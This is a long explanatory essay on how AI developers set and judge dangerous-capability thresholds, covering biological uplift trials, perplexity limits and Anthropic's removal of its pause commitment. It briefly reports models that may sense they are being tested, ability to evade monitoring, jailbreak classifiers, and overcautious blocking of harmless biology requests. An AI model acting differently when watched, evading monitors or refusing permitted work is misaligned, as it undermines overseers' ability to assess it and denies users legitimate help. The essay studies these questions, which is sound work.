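The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, follows from that threat. A model reaches the threshold when it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

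The developer then needs a way to test whether a model has crossed the threshold. Ideally, researchers would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, and see whether more of them built and released a weapon than in a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that are about as hard but involve a harmless pathogen. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise participants by chat, which shows where people get stuck and whether expert advice helps them. The cheapest method, and the most common one in 2024, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

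Answering such questions is much easier than guiding a novice through real laboratory work, so a model that answers badly is unlikely to be able to give dangerous help, but one that answers well is not necessarily able to either. Developers can allow for error by leaving a safety margin between the measured capability and the level they think dangerous. In practice, this means applying the safeguards once tests suggest that the model is close to that level.

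In the example, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting weapons advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. Secure storage matters because a thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's restrictions. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development once warning signs appeared.

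People can accept a commitment like this while disagreeing about how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards then, and someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than the tests. The compromise works less well when people disagree about attackers, because someone who thinks almost nobody would try to make such a weapon will object to expensive safeguards even after tests show that a model has the capability. Karnofsky's example doesn't address this objection, since it provisionally assumes that the commitment's benefits exceed its costs.

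### Current thresholds at three developers

Karnofsky found broadly similar commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all three companies have since rewritten theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 in April 2025, and OpenAI has since used the framework's "High" and "Critical" levels to assess models as recent as GPT-5.6. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

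The companies watch for different dangers. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but no separate one for cyber attacks.

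Setting a threshold involves judgements about likelihood, before anyone has tested a model. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Deciding what is plausible is much like the judgement UK officials make when they include a risk in the national assessment. Requiring measurability is reasonable, since nobody can apply a threshold they can't measure, but it leaves the least understood dangers without a threshold. Google DeepMind starts from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of them, so a path that nobody foresaw has no level.

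For biology, OpenAI and Anthropic have written similar thresholds with some important differences. A model reaches OpenAI's High level when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, quotes wording that compares this assistance with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Read literally, OpenAI's threshold would be reached first, since a model could help a novice make a known toxin without helping anyone to spread it or cause a catastrophe.

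The responses differ too. At its lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain access controls, security for the weights, filters for dangerous requests, and payments to outsiders who find ways around those filters. Google DeepMind (2025) added an earlier trigger, the tracked capability level, to its framework in April 2026. When a model reaches a tracked level, a proportionate assessment starts before the model gets to the critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. OpenAI lists safeguards and security controls for its High level, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance the misuse safeguards have to give.

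Unlike the example in Karnofsky's primer, Anthropic's policy has separate columns for what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry column is more demanding. For the most dangerous biological capabilities, Anthropic recommends that the industry secure model weights well enough that even well-resourced attackers would probably fail. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat early.

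The companies have also changed what they do when a safeguard is missing. Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the February 2026 rewrite that dropped this promise. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This argument is serious, but the new policy makes the response depend on what rivals do as well as on what the model can do. A threshold shared by all developers would remove this difficulty if they could all measure it the same way.

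### How measurable are the words?

The higher of Anthropic's two biological thresholds is the most carefully worded. It covers models able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose lack is now the main obstacle to developing novel chemical and biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A well-resourced team could use such a model for work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

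Footnotes clarify several of these terms. "Well-resourced" means having, for example, millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. "A small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. A catastrophic weapon is one that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world where the best available AI models were those of 2023.

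The 2023 baseline is especially useful because it is fixed, so it captures the whole increase in risk across successive models. If a developer compared each new model only with its predecessor, five models in a row could each raise an attacker's chance of success by 30% without any of them looking alarming, though together they would multiply it by 3.7 (these figures are invented). The baseline also becomes harder to use every year, because researchers have to find participants who will use old models and do without everything people have since learned from newer ones.

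Other words in the threshold are open to interpretation. It requires "end-to-end" design and deployment, which Anthropic breaks down into designing the agent, checking that it works, formulating it and spreading it, "as relevant". A model might be excellent at three of these and useless at the fourth, and someone would have to decide whether the fourth was relevant. Covid-19 is a clear standard for comparison because it has already happened, but no safe experiment can show how much damage a new agent would do.

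The threshold's most important omission is a success rate. "Could" succeed might mean that the team succeeds once in a hundred attempts or nine times in ten. Karnofsky's "substantial chance" and the "significantly help" in Anthropic's lower threshold don't specify a rate either. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every result of an experiment and still disagree about whether the model had met the threshold.

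Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is much more precise. One way to reach it is for models to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, so that two years' usual progress happens in one. If training runs normally became nine times more effective in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, they would have to become about 81 times more effective in a year to meet the threshold. Anthropic can be this exact because it can track its own staffing, costs and progress, whereas it has no such records for an attack that has never happened.

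Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for a "strong argument" that their safeguards are adequate. At the lower biological threshold, they have to argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This is a claim about a change in likelihood, so developers have to reason about probabilities to defend their safeguards, even if they defined the capability without them.

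### Four things to measure

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest metric because developers can measure it exactly and forecast it before training begins. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, because it is a very imperfect guide to risk. It has become a worse guide as developers have learned to build more capable models with less compute. A filter set at 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, judging by a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

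Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but benchmarks become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it has seen the answer key. A threshold of 95% would therefore never have been reached, and a threshold of 85% would have stopped distinguishing between models in 2023. Even with a new benchmark, someone has to decide which score indicates danger.

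Uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. It measures the threat more directly than the other metrics because it compares what people can do with and without the model, so it is the natural choice for biological thresholds. But it is slow and expensive to measure, and researchers have to use harmless substitutes for the real task. A result also holds only for the participants, tools and prompts in the study. A model may do better with different prompting, further training or extra software, so evaluators have to try hard to elicit its best performance.

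The fourth candidate is general predictive ability, which requires no particular threat at all. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. To score it, evaluators take a text the model has not seen, note the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all *n* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

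A lower score means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the measure pretraining loss because they take it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

### A shared limit on perplexity

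Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers use this score to set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most advances in AI come from better prediction of very large bodies of data. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

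Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But the proposal is incomplete as an if-then commitment. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two executives did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

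The great attraction of a limit on general ability is that it would apply even to a model with a dangerous skill that nobody had thought to test for. Ordinary thresholds cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, and UK officials who assessed known risks still had no scenario for volcanic ash or a coronavirus pandemic. But without a threat model, it is hard to explain why the general limit should be 0.70 rather than 0.60. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

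The speed of progress makes the choice harder. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on code from its own codebase. From these scores, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A safety margin of 0.02 would have given developers 11 months to prepare at the old rate, but gives them less than seven weeks at the new one.

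Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. 凤凰网 reports these figures along with Kaplan's other two objections. Developers could evade a limit by changing their training to make the loss look worse while leaving the model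 about as capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

OpenAI's own data support the main objection. Mowshowitz notes that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have let through almost everything OpenAI released in that time, including its first reasoning models. Research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, also supports the objection. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same held for the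 leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure it would, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Loss can also mislead about particular skills. Patel (2026) explains that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on the same task.

Scores are also hard to compare across companies because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 100 for each. If one company's system splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 200, the models score 0.77 and 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but differences in training data would remain.

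Kaplan would add three measurements: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the risks people fear, but each needs its own tests, and tests of overall capability can saturate, as MMLU did. Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, but not as one of several. A sudden fall in perplexity would be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly before training it further, especially for unexpected abilities. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

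### Deriving the threshold from a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues argue that before a developer sets a capability threshold, it should set a risk threshold, a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already set such limits. Under US aviation guidance, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind, although they accepted some level of risk with every release.

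The next step is a risk model, which traces the pathways from an AI model's capabilities to the harm. Analysts use it to set the capability threshold, where the risk would exceed the limit, and the response, which is the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. For a new model, the developer relies mainly on the capability threshold to decide what to do. It may also estimate the risk directly, but only as one consideration among several.

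Koessler and colleagues don't want developers to decide by risk alone, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and a developer that needs a low estimate has an incentive to produce one. But they see advantages in basing the capability threshold on a limit on acceptable risk. A company that sets this limit in advance can't persuade itself to accept more risk after seeing the results. It can apply the same standard to biology and cybersecurity, and so divide its safety effort more consistently. It can also replace a safeguard with a better one, because the limit doesn't specify how to prevent the harm.

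If risk estimates are too weak to decide whether to release a model, they are also too weak to set the capability threshold that decides it, and deriving the threshold earlier doesn't make them more accurate. Deriving it earlier does give the developer time to publish its assumptions before any particular product depends on them, and gives outsiders time to challenge them. Koessler and colleagues partly allow for the weakness of the estimates by recommending that the risk limit inform the capability threshold without fully determining it.

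Choosing the limit also requires value judgments that can't be derived from a risk model. Someone has to weigh possible deaths against an AI model's benefits, decide how much safeguards may cost and choose how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these choices. Some regulators already require developers to set thresholds. A regulator could also consider the combined risk from all developers, since the public may face five times the limit if five developers each stay just within it.

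### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a catastrophic biological attack. The developer assumes that groups make 10 attempts a year and that, without the model, each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The numbers are invented.

Without the model, the annual risk is about 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the model multiplies each group's chance of success by *m*, the added risk is approximately

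added risk = attempts × baseline chance × (*m* − 1)

With 10 attempts, the added risk reaches the limit when *m* is 2, so the developer should set its capability threshold at a doubling of the chance of success. In the table, only the number of attempts changes.

| Attempts a year | Annual risk without the model | Rise in success that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000% (11 times the baseline) |
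| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% (a doubling) |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% |

A model that raises the chance of success by 50% would be acceptable with 10 attempts a year and far over the limit with 100, even though the model and its test results are the same. The developer could also misjudge the baseline, even with the right number of attempts. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model, a 10% rise would reach the limit with only 10 attempts a year.

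Some of these thresholds are also much harder to test than others. Suppose that 20% of participants in a study complete a harmless laboratory task without the model and, generously, that any proportional rise in their success would carry over to a real attack. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10% rise, from 20% to 22%, would take about 6,500 in each. A developer that believed there were 100 attempts a year could therefore derive a threshold it had no practical way to test, and would have to apply the safeguards without waiting for proof of uplift.

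The same arithmetic shows how effective the safeguards must be. If the model makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed, it adds 4 in 10,000 to the annual risk with 10 attempts, so the safeguards have to remove at least three-quarters of the added risk. With 100 attempts, they have to remove at least 97.5%. More people might also try because the model is available. If attempts rose from 10 to 15 and each became 50% more likely to succeed, the added risk would be 1.25 in 10,000, which is over the limit even though neither the number of attempts nor the chance of success has doubled.

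A developer can therefore apply a capability threshold without estimating a likelihood, but needs such an estimate to justify the threshold it chose. Once the developer has chosen a doubling, its evaluators can compare two groups of participants without knowing how many terrorists exist. But the developer can't explain why it chose a doubling, and not a 10% rise or an elevenfold one, without estimating how many attacks would succeed anyway. Because the record is empty, that estimate has to be a judged probability. If the developer published it next to the threshold, other people could dispute it, and the developer would know when to reconsider the threshold. For example, if an intelligence agency found that 100 groups were trying instead of 10, the threshold would have to fall from a doubling to a 10% rise, even though no model had changed.

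## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed, and what companies then did

A developer that has set its threshold at, say, a doubling of an attacker's chance of success still has to decide whether a particular model has reached it, and the tests are rarely conclusive. In 2025, developers first switched on stronger safeguards against biological misuse because they couldn't show that their models were safe without them, although they hadn't shown that the models were dangerous either.

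### From test scores to a verdict

Evaluators start by running the tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the biological tests listed in its *System card* (2025) included knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts to get past the screening of DNA orders, and probing by experts. Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with basic internet resources alone or with Claude as well. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this trial and none from the six other developers it covers. With groups that small, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance, and someone with a good written plan would still have much to do before having a weapon.

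The evaluators then allow for abilities that the tests failed to draw out. They usually test a version of the model without its safeguards, since a model may refuse tasks it is able to do. They also have to prompt it well, which is easy to get wrong. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

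Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in training scale. In the same October 2024 review, the company conceded that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin, and that it couldn't predict the margin confidently with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence shows the capability, rules it out or does neither. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is a doubling of success, and the developer adds a margin by ruling the capability out only if the true rise is shown to be below 1.5-fold. A trial that puts the rise between 2.2-fold and 4-fold shows the capability, and one that puts it between 0.9-fold and 1.3-fold rules it out. But most trials are small and give wide ranges, such as 0.8-fold to 3-fold, which do neither.

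This inconclusive result became common because question-and-answer tests can't show that a strong model is dangerous. For years developers could easily rule out the danger because weak models failed these tests, but then models began to pass them. Evidence of danger would have to come from large laboratory trials, which take months, while new models arrive every few weeks.

A developer therefore has to decide in advance what to do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If nobody could make that case, the stronger safeguards applied. This rule is sensible if unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a missed danger. That comparison depends partly on how likely an attack is, so the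 developer still has to estimate that likelihood, but only roughly.

### The first precautionary upgrades

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic had tested the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and concluded that ASL-2 was enough. Opus 4 did clearly better on the important tests, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution.

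Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a substantial upgrade. The company added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get a model to give long chains of dangerous help. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights, and began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to be caught.

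OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate software by itself. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as having High capability in biology and turned on the safeguards for that level.

Acting early let Anthropic practise with its new protections before it was sure it needed them. The company said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, that question was still unresolved. A precaution adopted because nobody can rule out a danger tends to stay in place, since the danger is harder to rule out with each new model.

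### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether models of that generation could help a novice comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory.

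The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models before the assignment. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

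Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

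Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without them. These success rates were far below what the researchers had assumed when they chose the trial's size, and below what subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted.

| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
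| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The null result is only weak evidence that the models don't help novices. Participants who used the models succeeded 0.79 times as often as those who didn't, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If 6.6% of people succeed without the models, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

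Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they took about six days less. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

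Whether 1.42 is worrying depends on the threshold. In the previous section's invented example, a developer that expected 10 attacks a year could accept up to a doubling, and one that expected 100 could accept a rise of only 10%. The central estimate is below the first limit and far above the second. The interval includes both limits and also no effect, so neither developer could use the trial to prove or rule out that its threshold had been crossed.

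Hong and colleagues also recorded why the models didn't help more. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in DNA assembly they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching someone else do them.

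The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants worked alone, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, restrictions that a determined group would not face.

The trial is weaker evidence about later models. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and it has since released several stronger generations. A better model, or one connected to specialist software, might stop making mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. The baseline should stay useful for longer. Researchers now know that about 7% of novices with a laboratory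 and the internet finish such a sequence in eight weeks, and can use that figure to plan larger trials. The gap between excellent test scores and poor laboratory results is also a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof of danger.

### The end of the implied pause

From the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. A reader could reasonably conclude that the company would pause if its safeguards were late. Anthropic removed that language when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, six days after the date on the trial paper.

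Anthropic had already changed earlier versions of its policy under pressure. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the time of the Opus 4 release, points out that the policy then in force didn't publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed those safeguards. Earlier that month, the company had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this revision minor, and it may have been, but a promise to meet a standard is weaker than it sounds if the company can edit the standard shortly before having to meet it.

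The first of the company's three main reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had become hard to apply. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold and the one above it with a single threshold at the higher level. It also dropped the promise that, once a model crossed the lower threshold, the company would write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which covered some of the same material. Still, a critic could fairly say that the company removed the lower threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that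 its models were below it.

The second reason was that the old rules gave the people assessing a model a strong motive to find that it hadn't crossed a threshold, if declaring a crossing would trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Such a finding would falsely reassure outsiders. The third reason was competition from less careful companies.

Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. GovAI reports that many had read it as binding, that Anthropic had failed to correct them, and that some lost trust in the company when it dropped the promise. The promise had always had an exception, but this was in a footnote rather than in the main text with the promise. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any competitor about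 to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

GovAI's view started out rather negative and became more positive. Its researchers worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, it could keep the promise to pause and fall behind, keep it but invoke the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option because a company that has to invoke an exception is tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk is small even when it isn't. They think that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

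The argument from incentives is the strongest of Anthropic's three, but it proves less than it seems to. Even if no pause would follow, an assessor still has reasons to avoid an alarming conclusion, which could worry customers, investors and regulators. The old promise to pause also made crossing a threshold matter to people outside the company. A developer is more likely to announce a crossing honestly if it can carry on much as before, but the announcement is then less likely to change anything.

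### Risk Reports in place of a trigger

Version 3.0 replaced the pause with Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. Each report has to describe the threats, test results and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

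The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and make the final decision about the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that competitors already pose. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request such a review. GovAI's researchers welcome the reports, particularly because they cover internal models, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

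Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's April 2026 system card, reports that Anthropic put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. The model had reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on judgement. It concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1, the lower biological threshold, which covers known weapons. That largely settled the question of CB-1, and the debate moved to CB-2, the higher threshold for novel weapons.

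In late May Anthropic reworded CB-2. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make a weapon far worse than Covid-19. The new version requires a model to substitute for scarce experts, but the weapon can be less destructive. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, came out in June. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the company judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the 2025 rule, such an unclear judgement would arguably have triggered the next level of protection.

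Anthropic did not declare that the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it extended the biological safeguards for the public version, Fable 5, much as its policy prescribes for CB-2. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because too many of them were harmless. It continued to block work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. Researchers who need that kind of help can apply for access to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

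In its September decision on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reasoned differently than it had about Opus 4. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from the previous Mythos model and still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying. In 2025 Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It can now point to remaining weaknesses to argue that a model which does very well on most tests is still below it. This is reasonable if the weaknesses would stop an attacker, but a team of experts might make up for them, and the next model might not have them.

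An outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5, found the evidence insufficient. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, and asks Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations, run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic reported a trial with people. Teams had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scientific problems, one of which concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged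 which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees with the decision, but asks what higher number would have changed it. The lack of a stated number is the most important gap in the method. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, and the verdict stayed the same. If the company had said in advance that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would count as a crossing, outsiders could see how close the model was. Mowshowitz also doubts that judging each small step against the one before will reveal a sudden change soon enough. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its misalignment assessment, the possibility that this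 is more common than the company believes.

### Ratings in words

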